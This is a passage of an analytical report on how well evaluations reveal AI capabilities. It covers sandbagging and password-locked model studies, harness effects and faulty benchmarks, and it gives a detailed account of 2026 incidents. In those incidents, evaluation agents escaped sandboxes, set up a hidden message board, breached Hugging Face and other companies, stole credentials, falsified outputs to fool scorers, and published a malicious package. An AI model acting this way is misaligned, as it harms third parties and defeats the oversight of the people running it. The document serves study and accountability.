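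Prediction is also difficult because loss has a floor above zero, the E in the 2022 formula, and nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects a small fall in loss to bring a larger gain in ability as models approach that floor, so a step from 0.70 to 0.68 might matter more than one from 0.90 to 0.88. thezvi also questions whether lower loss caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models has been improving at once.

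Comparing companies' losses would also take some work, because companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, and both choices affect the loss. Microsoft showed that this problem is solvable by testing one of its models on OpenAI's sample, with the text divided the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819. Agreeing on when to stop would be harder. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would check.

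Even so, a limit on loss could be useful. Developers could set one without predicting what new abilities will appear, then stop and look for them when a model reaches it. They would still have to know which abilities to look for, and Pachocki concedes that "we may not be testing for them today".

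## Whether tests find everything a system can do

A capability test may understate what a model can do, because a better prompt or better tools might bring out more. It is hard to say how much more, and some tests overstate a model's abilities.

### Why a score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell a model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. On this definition, a tester can prove that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that the model lacks it.

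The same point holds for tools and further training. Let s(e) be the model's score when somebody uses method e, which covers the prompt, the tools and any extra training. The tester tries a set of methods T and reports the best score. The people who later get hold of the model try a set of methods U. If U contains everything in T and more besides, then

max s(e) over T ≤ max s(e) over U

The tester's score is therefore a lower bound on what people will get out of the model. They may only match that score or they may far exceed it, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

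GPT-3 had been out for months before anyone discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning, as Bowman recounts. In a LessWrong discussion of one early example, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a user wrote that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had almost quit several times. In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems raised the share that a later version of GPT-3 got right from 17.7% to 78.7%.

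The model's weights were the same in both cases. Someone using ordinary tests would have correctly reported that it solved about 18% of the problems, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that it couldn't solve the rest. OpenAI was not careless here, since nobody had invented the technique yet.

Today's leading models reason at length without any such prompt, so this gap has closed, but smaller gaps still turn up. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored models on whether they hold back from giving advice nobody asked for. GPT-5 scored 5.91, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 8.27. One instruction to hold back raised GPT-5's score to 9.32, so its low score reflected its propensity rather than its capability. The experiment used only 26 conversations, but the difference is large.

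A high score also has limits as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) agree in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that succeeds at a task has proved it can do that task. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, it will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same source. But attackers don't pick their problems from a standard set, and the share of those problems the model could solve may be higher or lower.

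### When a test could limit the risk from above

Regulators mostly want to know the worst a model could do, and a lower bound on its abilities doesn't establish that. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a test might. The developer assembles a team to stand in for the people it is worried about. If the team is at least as capable as those people and still can't get the model to do the harmful thing, those people probably can't either. For example, a developer worried about lone terrorists could hire 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the likely attackers.

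Whether this works depends on who the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government's specialists, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it specifically for the dangerous task. In terms of the inequality, T then contains methods that are missing from U. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends testing models without their safeguards, because anyone who steals a model can easily remove the safeguards with a little more training. But testers have no such advantage once the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

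A test result also holds only while circumstances stay the same. If researchers invent a better harness next spring, this autumn's result will no longer set an upper limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. That is sensible for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

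Finally, the test has to be at least as easy as causing the harm. Testers can't have a model cause a real epidemic, so they give it a similar task or one of the easier steps. A model that fails at an easy step will usually fail at the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model that narrowly fails at every step might get what it lacks from material in its prompt, such as a manual the attacker supplies.

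Even a developer that meets these conditions has to decide when to stop testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that there will always be some way to raise a model's score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. The AI Security Institute describes several methods, such as building an agent around the model or having several copies of it criticise one another, and warns that testers who skip them may seriously underestimate what the model can do. Each method takes time and money, so a developer with a release date has a reason to stop early.

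All of this concerns people who misuse a model. The risk from a model that causes harm on its own is harder to limit, because testers have to be as good at using the model's abilities as the model is. They can train it on the task and reward good answers, but only if they can tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Testers have some advantage, since they can spend a week checking what an agent did in five minutes. But the best way for a model to do a task may differ from the way a person would do it. Redwood Research points out that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. Training them to work like the experts might have made them worse.

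Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper limit on capability with current methods, while Redwood Research calls the matter "a messy empirical question". Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, but they seem to be right that tests can't provide strict guarantees. A contributor to the discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* suggests a weaker aim. Testers could estimate a range for what a model might do with better methods, and the developer could treat the model as dangerous if the top of the range crosses a set level. The estimate might be wrong, but other people could check it, and it would be more useful than reporting only that the model failed the test.

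### Experiments with hidden abilities

Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them, to see how well testers could uncover an ability that doesn't show, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. On programming and mathematics problems, training the model on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of it. On multiple-choice exams, recovery took a few hundred examples. The ability to explain what was wrong with faulty code never fully returned when the researchers trained on reference explanations. Training on one kind of problem often restored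 performance on others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the worked solutions came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, and they say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

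When a tester had no good examples but could tell a right answer from a wrong one, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's programming ability. It did worse on mathematics, because the model's visible answers were so bad that there was hardly ever anything to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid abilities in models, then compared training with methods that take fewer resources to recover them. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, where they had hidden the model's ability more thoroughly, only further training worked. They recommended that testers train the model whenever they can.

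*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) makes that advice look less secure. The researchers tried several methods on two password-locked models. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 51% and 58%. Two versions of ordinary further training reached only 18% to 39%, and one of them varied by 17 percentage points between repeats. But on another model, whose ability was more thoroughly hidden, the worked examples reached only 27%, while training reached 55% to 58%. A tester who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated at least one of these models. The researchers' own method, which adjusts a small number of the model's internal components, reached about 52% on both password-locked models and 57% on the other.

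The testers in these experiments knew that something was hidden, but those in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not know whether a given model was hiding anything. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 hours of work to find out which ones, and it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. In another round, it had 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

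Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model in the game. The testers still struggled to tell these models from the harmless ones, which sometimes improved too. But a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. The game involved few models and one team of testers, so its results show that detection can fail but don't measure how often it does.

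The successes are only partly reassuring, because researchers hid these abilities artificially, and naturally hidden abilities might be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that they had locked from the beginning of training, and they needed two to four times as many examples to unlock them.

The successes also depend on somebody knowing the correct answers, or at least being able to recognise them. For abilities beyond human skill, perhaps nobody can do either. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used three realistic difficulties to test ways of getting truthful answers from models on tasks that people can't supervise, and no technique reliably did well on all of them. Hacking is a partial exception, because a computer can check whether an attack worked even if no person could have devised it. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, testers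 have no examples of kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered.

### How much the set-up matters

Ordinary differences between tests can matter as much as any hidden ability. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of security skills, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples of one common type of flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that when researchers gave the same model a new harness, called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had called the model harmless based on the first result would have been wrong about a product already on sale.

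On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it works from. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, since every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do, because customers can use OpenAI's features too.

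But a harness can also do the work that people credit to the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a program and had a very small model look for them. Its harness included hand-written rules for spotting suspicious code, a collection of prepared attacks and a tool that detects crashes. Together, the model and harness found all nine. Without those parts, the model found none that it could demonstrate with a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. Such a combination could do damage, so a government that restricts access to the most powerful models may miss a danger that comes mostly from the software around a weak one.

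Even with the model and the harness fixed, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they counted as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

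Readers can't allow for these choices unless testers report them, and academic researchers usually don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Many leading models can either reason at length before answering or skip this step, and the choice greatly affects how well they perform. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models stated which setting the researchers had used, and 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the test date.

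The models were usually out of date as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. The gap was only 3.52 points in the small group of papers that gave the test date, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a legislator who reads that AI cannot diagnose a disease may be reading about a cheap model with its reasoning switched off. In this respect, outsiders who rely on published research are likely to underestimate AI more than the companies do.

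### When models recognise a test

In one experimental run at OpenAI, the rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually find such cases by reading a model's written reasoning, so they will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. But a model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it.

Most tests of capability are little affected if the model recognizes that it is being tested, just as students who know they are sitting an exam still have to know the answers. Recognition would matter if the model then did worse on purpose.

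Tests of propensity are much more vulnerable, because a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Bowman wrote in 2023 that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances in which they are trained, and so are more likely to learn to behave as expected in those circumstances and unexpectedly elsewhere. He thought something like this probably played some role in the strange, manipulative behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which the company had tested extensively before launch.

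Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't let a model commit a real crime, such as robbing a bank. Some use honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. If the model tries to do harm, testers have learned something important about it. If it doesn't, Barnett and Thiergart point out, it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Good behaviour in a honeypot is therefore stronger evidence when the model rarely recognises tests.

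### Faulty tests and inflated scores

A test score is a lower bound on a model's skill only if the model had not already seen the problems. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the best-known test of programming skill, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and automatic checks decide whether the model has solved each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Marcus described this problem to the Senate in 2023, and it can make a score overstate the model's skill.

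OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The two faults push the score in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. OpenAI said the test was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. It has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and found faults there.

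Automatic judges can exaggerate danger too. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small models try 225 times to trick Claude Sonnet 4 into giving harmful help. Another language model judged that 40% of the attempts had succeeded. A person who read those responses found none that would help someone cause harm. The judge had often mistaken a neatly organised refusal for an answer. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61% and the person's was 46%. Only one person read the responses, and nobody checked their decisions, but other automatic graders using a stricter scale also found much less harmful material from Claude than from GPT-4o.

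Even an accurate measure of a model's capability may be a poor predictor of what happens when people use it. In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, some with the help of AI models and the others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without. Someone who had seen only how well models answer written biology questions would probably have expected the AI group to do much better.

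Those percentages come from about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they helped a few. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, and no comparable trial with them had appeared by October. It would be a mistake to rely on the old result for the new models, just as it was a mistake to assume that a model with a high biology score would greatly help a beginner.

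### What a thousand clean runs can show

As with agents that might break out of a test environment, 1,000 clean runs still leave a failure rate of about 0.3% possible at 95% confidence. In a million uses, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. More clean runs lower the limit:

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
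| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or zero. But tests can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will show no failures about 90% of the time, while a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

The runs also have to be independent. A developer might reach 1,000 by running each of ten scenarios 100 times. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the developer has only ten observations and can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

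More importantly, the calculation applies only if real use resembles the test. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the developer never thought to include, the 1,000 clean runs provide no evidence about them. An agent that failed in all of those uses would fail 10,000 times in a million. More runs of the same test wouldn't help, and they wouldn't help much with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

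Developers can make their tests more like real use by taking cases from their customers' conversations, as OpenAI does. This works well for things people already do with AI but less well for a new ability, because the old conversations were with models that didn't have it.

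## What developers knew in the agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company knew they might be able to hack. Anthropic's models were taking similar tests when they broke into other organisations' systems. The companies were mostly unaware of things other than whether the models could hack, and these varied from case to case. The best evidence is about OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that three outside researchers published a review.

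### The weeks before the attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must build a working attack that uses it. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off its usual filters against hacking to see the most its models could do. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own computers.

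Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On 8 May, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the notes worked as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

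So some people at OpenAI knew more than six weeks before the attack that its agents could get out and were exchanging messages. The technical report doesn't record what that team did about it.

OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 27 June, the day after agents in an ExploitGym run had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Representative Casar's letter mentioned this alert but did not show who read it. According to the technical report, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way around the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

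On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. After another alert the next day, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. This time OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board, which their on-call staff had identified eight days before the second alert.

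Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The attack of 11 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted. Most of the agents that later joined the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training happened while the first message board was in use. By leaving the board open, the company may have taught the model to look for message boards. The agents soon found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory.

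On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to extract confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and it worked. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the servers. Within 13 hours they had gone from one machine to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of linked servers). In total, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded some internal data and four private code repositories.

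Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses AI to sort through security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that autonomous agents ran from start to finish, in more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

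OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because its agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, its security tools alerted it to unusual activity on its research computers. Agents running on another unreleased model had found keys left behind by earlier agents and were using them to take over parts of the company's systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to OpenAI's own security software. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

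The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced what had happened and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours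 before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They didn't submit these flags because they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

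As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags straight away, but they broke into another company to get around a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's own accounts emphasize the agents' search for ready-made solutions more.

The reports also disagree about whether the agents understood what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the board's research to be useful to many agents and were generally inclined to help one another. By August, OpenAI was also describing the agents' actions as misaligned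 with the goals of their tasks.

The agents could probably do more together than any could alone. Some whose own tasks looked hopeless volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. A test that runs each agent separately, as this one was supposed to, can't measure what agents can do together. But the investigators found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped, and they never saw the agents find a general way to fool the scorer.

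Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified output, though every example they found was a small and obvious trial. The agents' reasoning suggests that the falsified output was meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports cover different records.

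The investigators had too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on Sol. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they say they can't rule out that it lied. The figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, since a simple text search for agents that used the board returned 1,196 transcripts. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on Sol's judgement. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could study and could remove unpublished information from their report, although they say the report mentions every important removal.

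They did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, but OpenAI did. It reviewed the written reasoning from its training runs and found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and training rewarded it. Messages between agents did not become much more frequent, but a growing share of them involved serious breaches, such as passing on data.

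OpenAI had all this reasoning on file before July, but nobody had looked for these patterns because the company's monitoring focused on how its staff used coding agents. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That sounds plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for.

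### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in tests with Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, Claude did have access, and neither firm had noticed. The earliest break-in happened in April.

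Claude's hacking skill can't have surprised Anthropic, which had been testing its models' hacking since February 2025. In these cases, Claude used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get online, while Claude already had an open connection. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and getting into a database that held several hundred rows. It recognised at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

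Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

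The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. The open connection explains most of what happened with the research model, but it explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package. To get one, it looked for a phone number and tried to obtain money to pay for it. Anthropic thought a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test. By September, Anthropic was most worried about this model's reckless behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

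In the fourth and oldest case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic says its July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR. It has since extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

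Anthropic had already described the tendency behind these break-ins in general terms while records of an actual break-in were still unread in its files. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, the company warned that the model could sometimes take "concerning actions to work around obstacles", and that Opus 4.6 could too.

Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents during Irregular's tests, so several developers were relying on the same outside firm to contain their models. A developer that relies on an outside firm in this way can know its own model well and still be wrong about what the model is connected to.

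### The Medicare portal and the British test

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was about three weeks after one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents on the internet without permission, and nine days before the first alert that OpenAI describes. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI's report of 26 August, which was mainly about Hugging Face, doesn't mention the portal. The Australian parliament held a hearing on 6 October.

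On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, again without the usual safeguards against hacking. All the other cases involved a mistake about internet access. This case is the clearest evidence about propensity because a faulty sandbox can't explain what the model did.

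| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | What the developer knew and what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Knew of the hacking skill, and from May that agents were getting online. Missed how far they would go and how well they would cooperate |
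| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Knew of the hacking skill. Missed the open connection and its models' response to real targets |
| Another organisation (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September | Knew that this model sometimes worked around obstacles in worrying ways. Missed the break-in, even in its July search |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Known to OpenAI in August | To the Australian government, 10 September | Knew from May that agents were getting online. Missed the access for weeks |
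| UK institute's test (Anthropic's model) | Before 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Knew of the hacking skill. Unauthorised actions followed even though the internet access was intended |

### Skill, tendency and containment

These companies all knew their models could hack, and the tests were measuring that ability. One could conclude that lawmakers are wrong to say companies don't know what their systems can do, and that the companies misjudged only what their systems tend to do and how well they had contained those systems.

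That account is too lenient on OpenAI, because a company that designs a sandbox has to estimate what the agent inside can do. If the agent gets out, the estimate may have been too low. OpenAI says it balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In July it also said that Sol had shown "theoretical capabilities" in the UK institute's tests, and that the break-in implied they applied to real systems. OpenAI therefore had test results showing the skill but had not fully believed that it would carry over to real systems.

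This excuse gets weaker from May onwards. By 5 July, OpenAI had seen its agents get onto the internet and take over the software meant to contain them. It blocked the routes it had found and restarted the tests two days later, which was safe only if the agents couldn't find another route. They found one within about a day. I think restarting the tests was the worst decision in the affair.

It is harder to say what OpenAI knew about its agents' propensities. OpenAI had studied for a decade how AI systems cheat to get a reward, so it knew the general tendency well. It apparently didn't know how strongly the tendency depended on circumstances. Agents were more likely to use the message board when their task was harder or they had longer to work on it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall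 more than a hundredfold when the model had the same instructions and surrounding software as in OpenAI's products. OpenAI could have run such a test before July. It might not have thought to include messages from other agents before May, but after that it had seen such messages.

For Anthropic, the research model's break-in was mainly a failure of containment. Opus 4.7's was partly a containment failure too, but the model carried on after recognising a real company, and a better firewall would hide that problem without fixing it. Mythos 5's behaviour was worse, and the British test makes it harder to blame on a false belief that the internet was simulated. In the January and Medicare cases, the plainest failure was that nobody noticed for weeks or months.

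On this evidence, lawmakers would be more accurate to say that companies don't know what their systems are doing. That complaint would also be easier to act on, since companies mostly had the records and could have read them sooner.

### What a few reported cases can't show

These cases don't show how often agents break into systems in general, because the rate depends enormously on the situation. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but its search missed some transcripts. On OpenAI's message board, more than 90% of the established agents joined an attack. Neither figure can be applied to a customer's coding agent.

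The known cases are also a biased sample. The public hears about a break-in if the victim catches it, or if the developer looks for it and decides to report it. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic's count went from none to four in seven weeks because it searched its old records. Other companies may have reported no break-ins only because they haven't searched for them.

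The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. So many cases make it hard to dismiss the break-ins as freak events, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

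The cases also don't show much about the products people buy, because the companies had switched off safeguards for the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they weren't asked to check this.

The UK institute's test is more useful here because it was a planned observation of 122 runs, so counting the bad runs gives a rate. One bad run would be a rate of 0.8%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 4.5%. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been about 2.5%.

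## Whether companies know more than they tell

OpenAI and Anthropic had records of some of their agents' break-ins for weeks or months before anyone there recognised the break-ins. Parents and some senators make a harsher accusation about chatbots, saying the companies know what their products do to people and stay silent because the products make money.

### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from three parents. Two had lost sons to suicide after long use of chatbots, and the third had a son in residential care. Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said that profit motivates "these companies" and that "they know exactly what is going on", according to the transcript, *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

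He first cited two Meta whistleblowers who had worked on the company's virtual-reality products. A week earlier, they had testified that Meta knew its platforms harmed children. Their testimony may well show how Meta treats bad news, but it wasn't about chatbots, and it isn't evidence about OpenAI or Character.AI, the companies that the three families were suing.

Hawley had better evidence later in the hearing. The month before, Reuters had published Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Having written a rule that permitted such conversations, Meta could hardly claim that it had never thought of them. But Hawley then asked two mothers whose sons had used Character.AI to confirm that the same thing had happened to them, and said that although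 it was a different company, "it's the same policy". Their sons had received sexual messages, but nobody at the hearing produced such a policy from Character.AI.

Megan Garcia, one of the two mothers, also said the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". She was talking mainly about design, such as chatbots that pose as romantic partners and keep children online. A company can know that it has built an engaging product without knowing that a particular child is in danger. Garcia also said Character.AI would not let her see her son's last messages because it considered them trade secrets. That complaint is harder to answer, because the company had information about his death that she did not.

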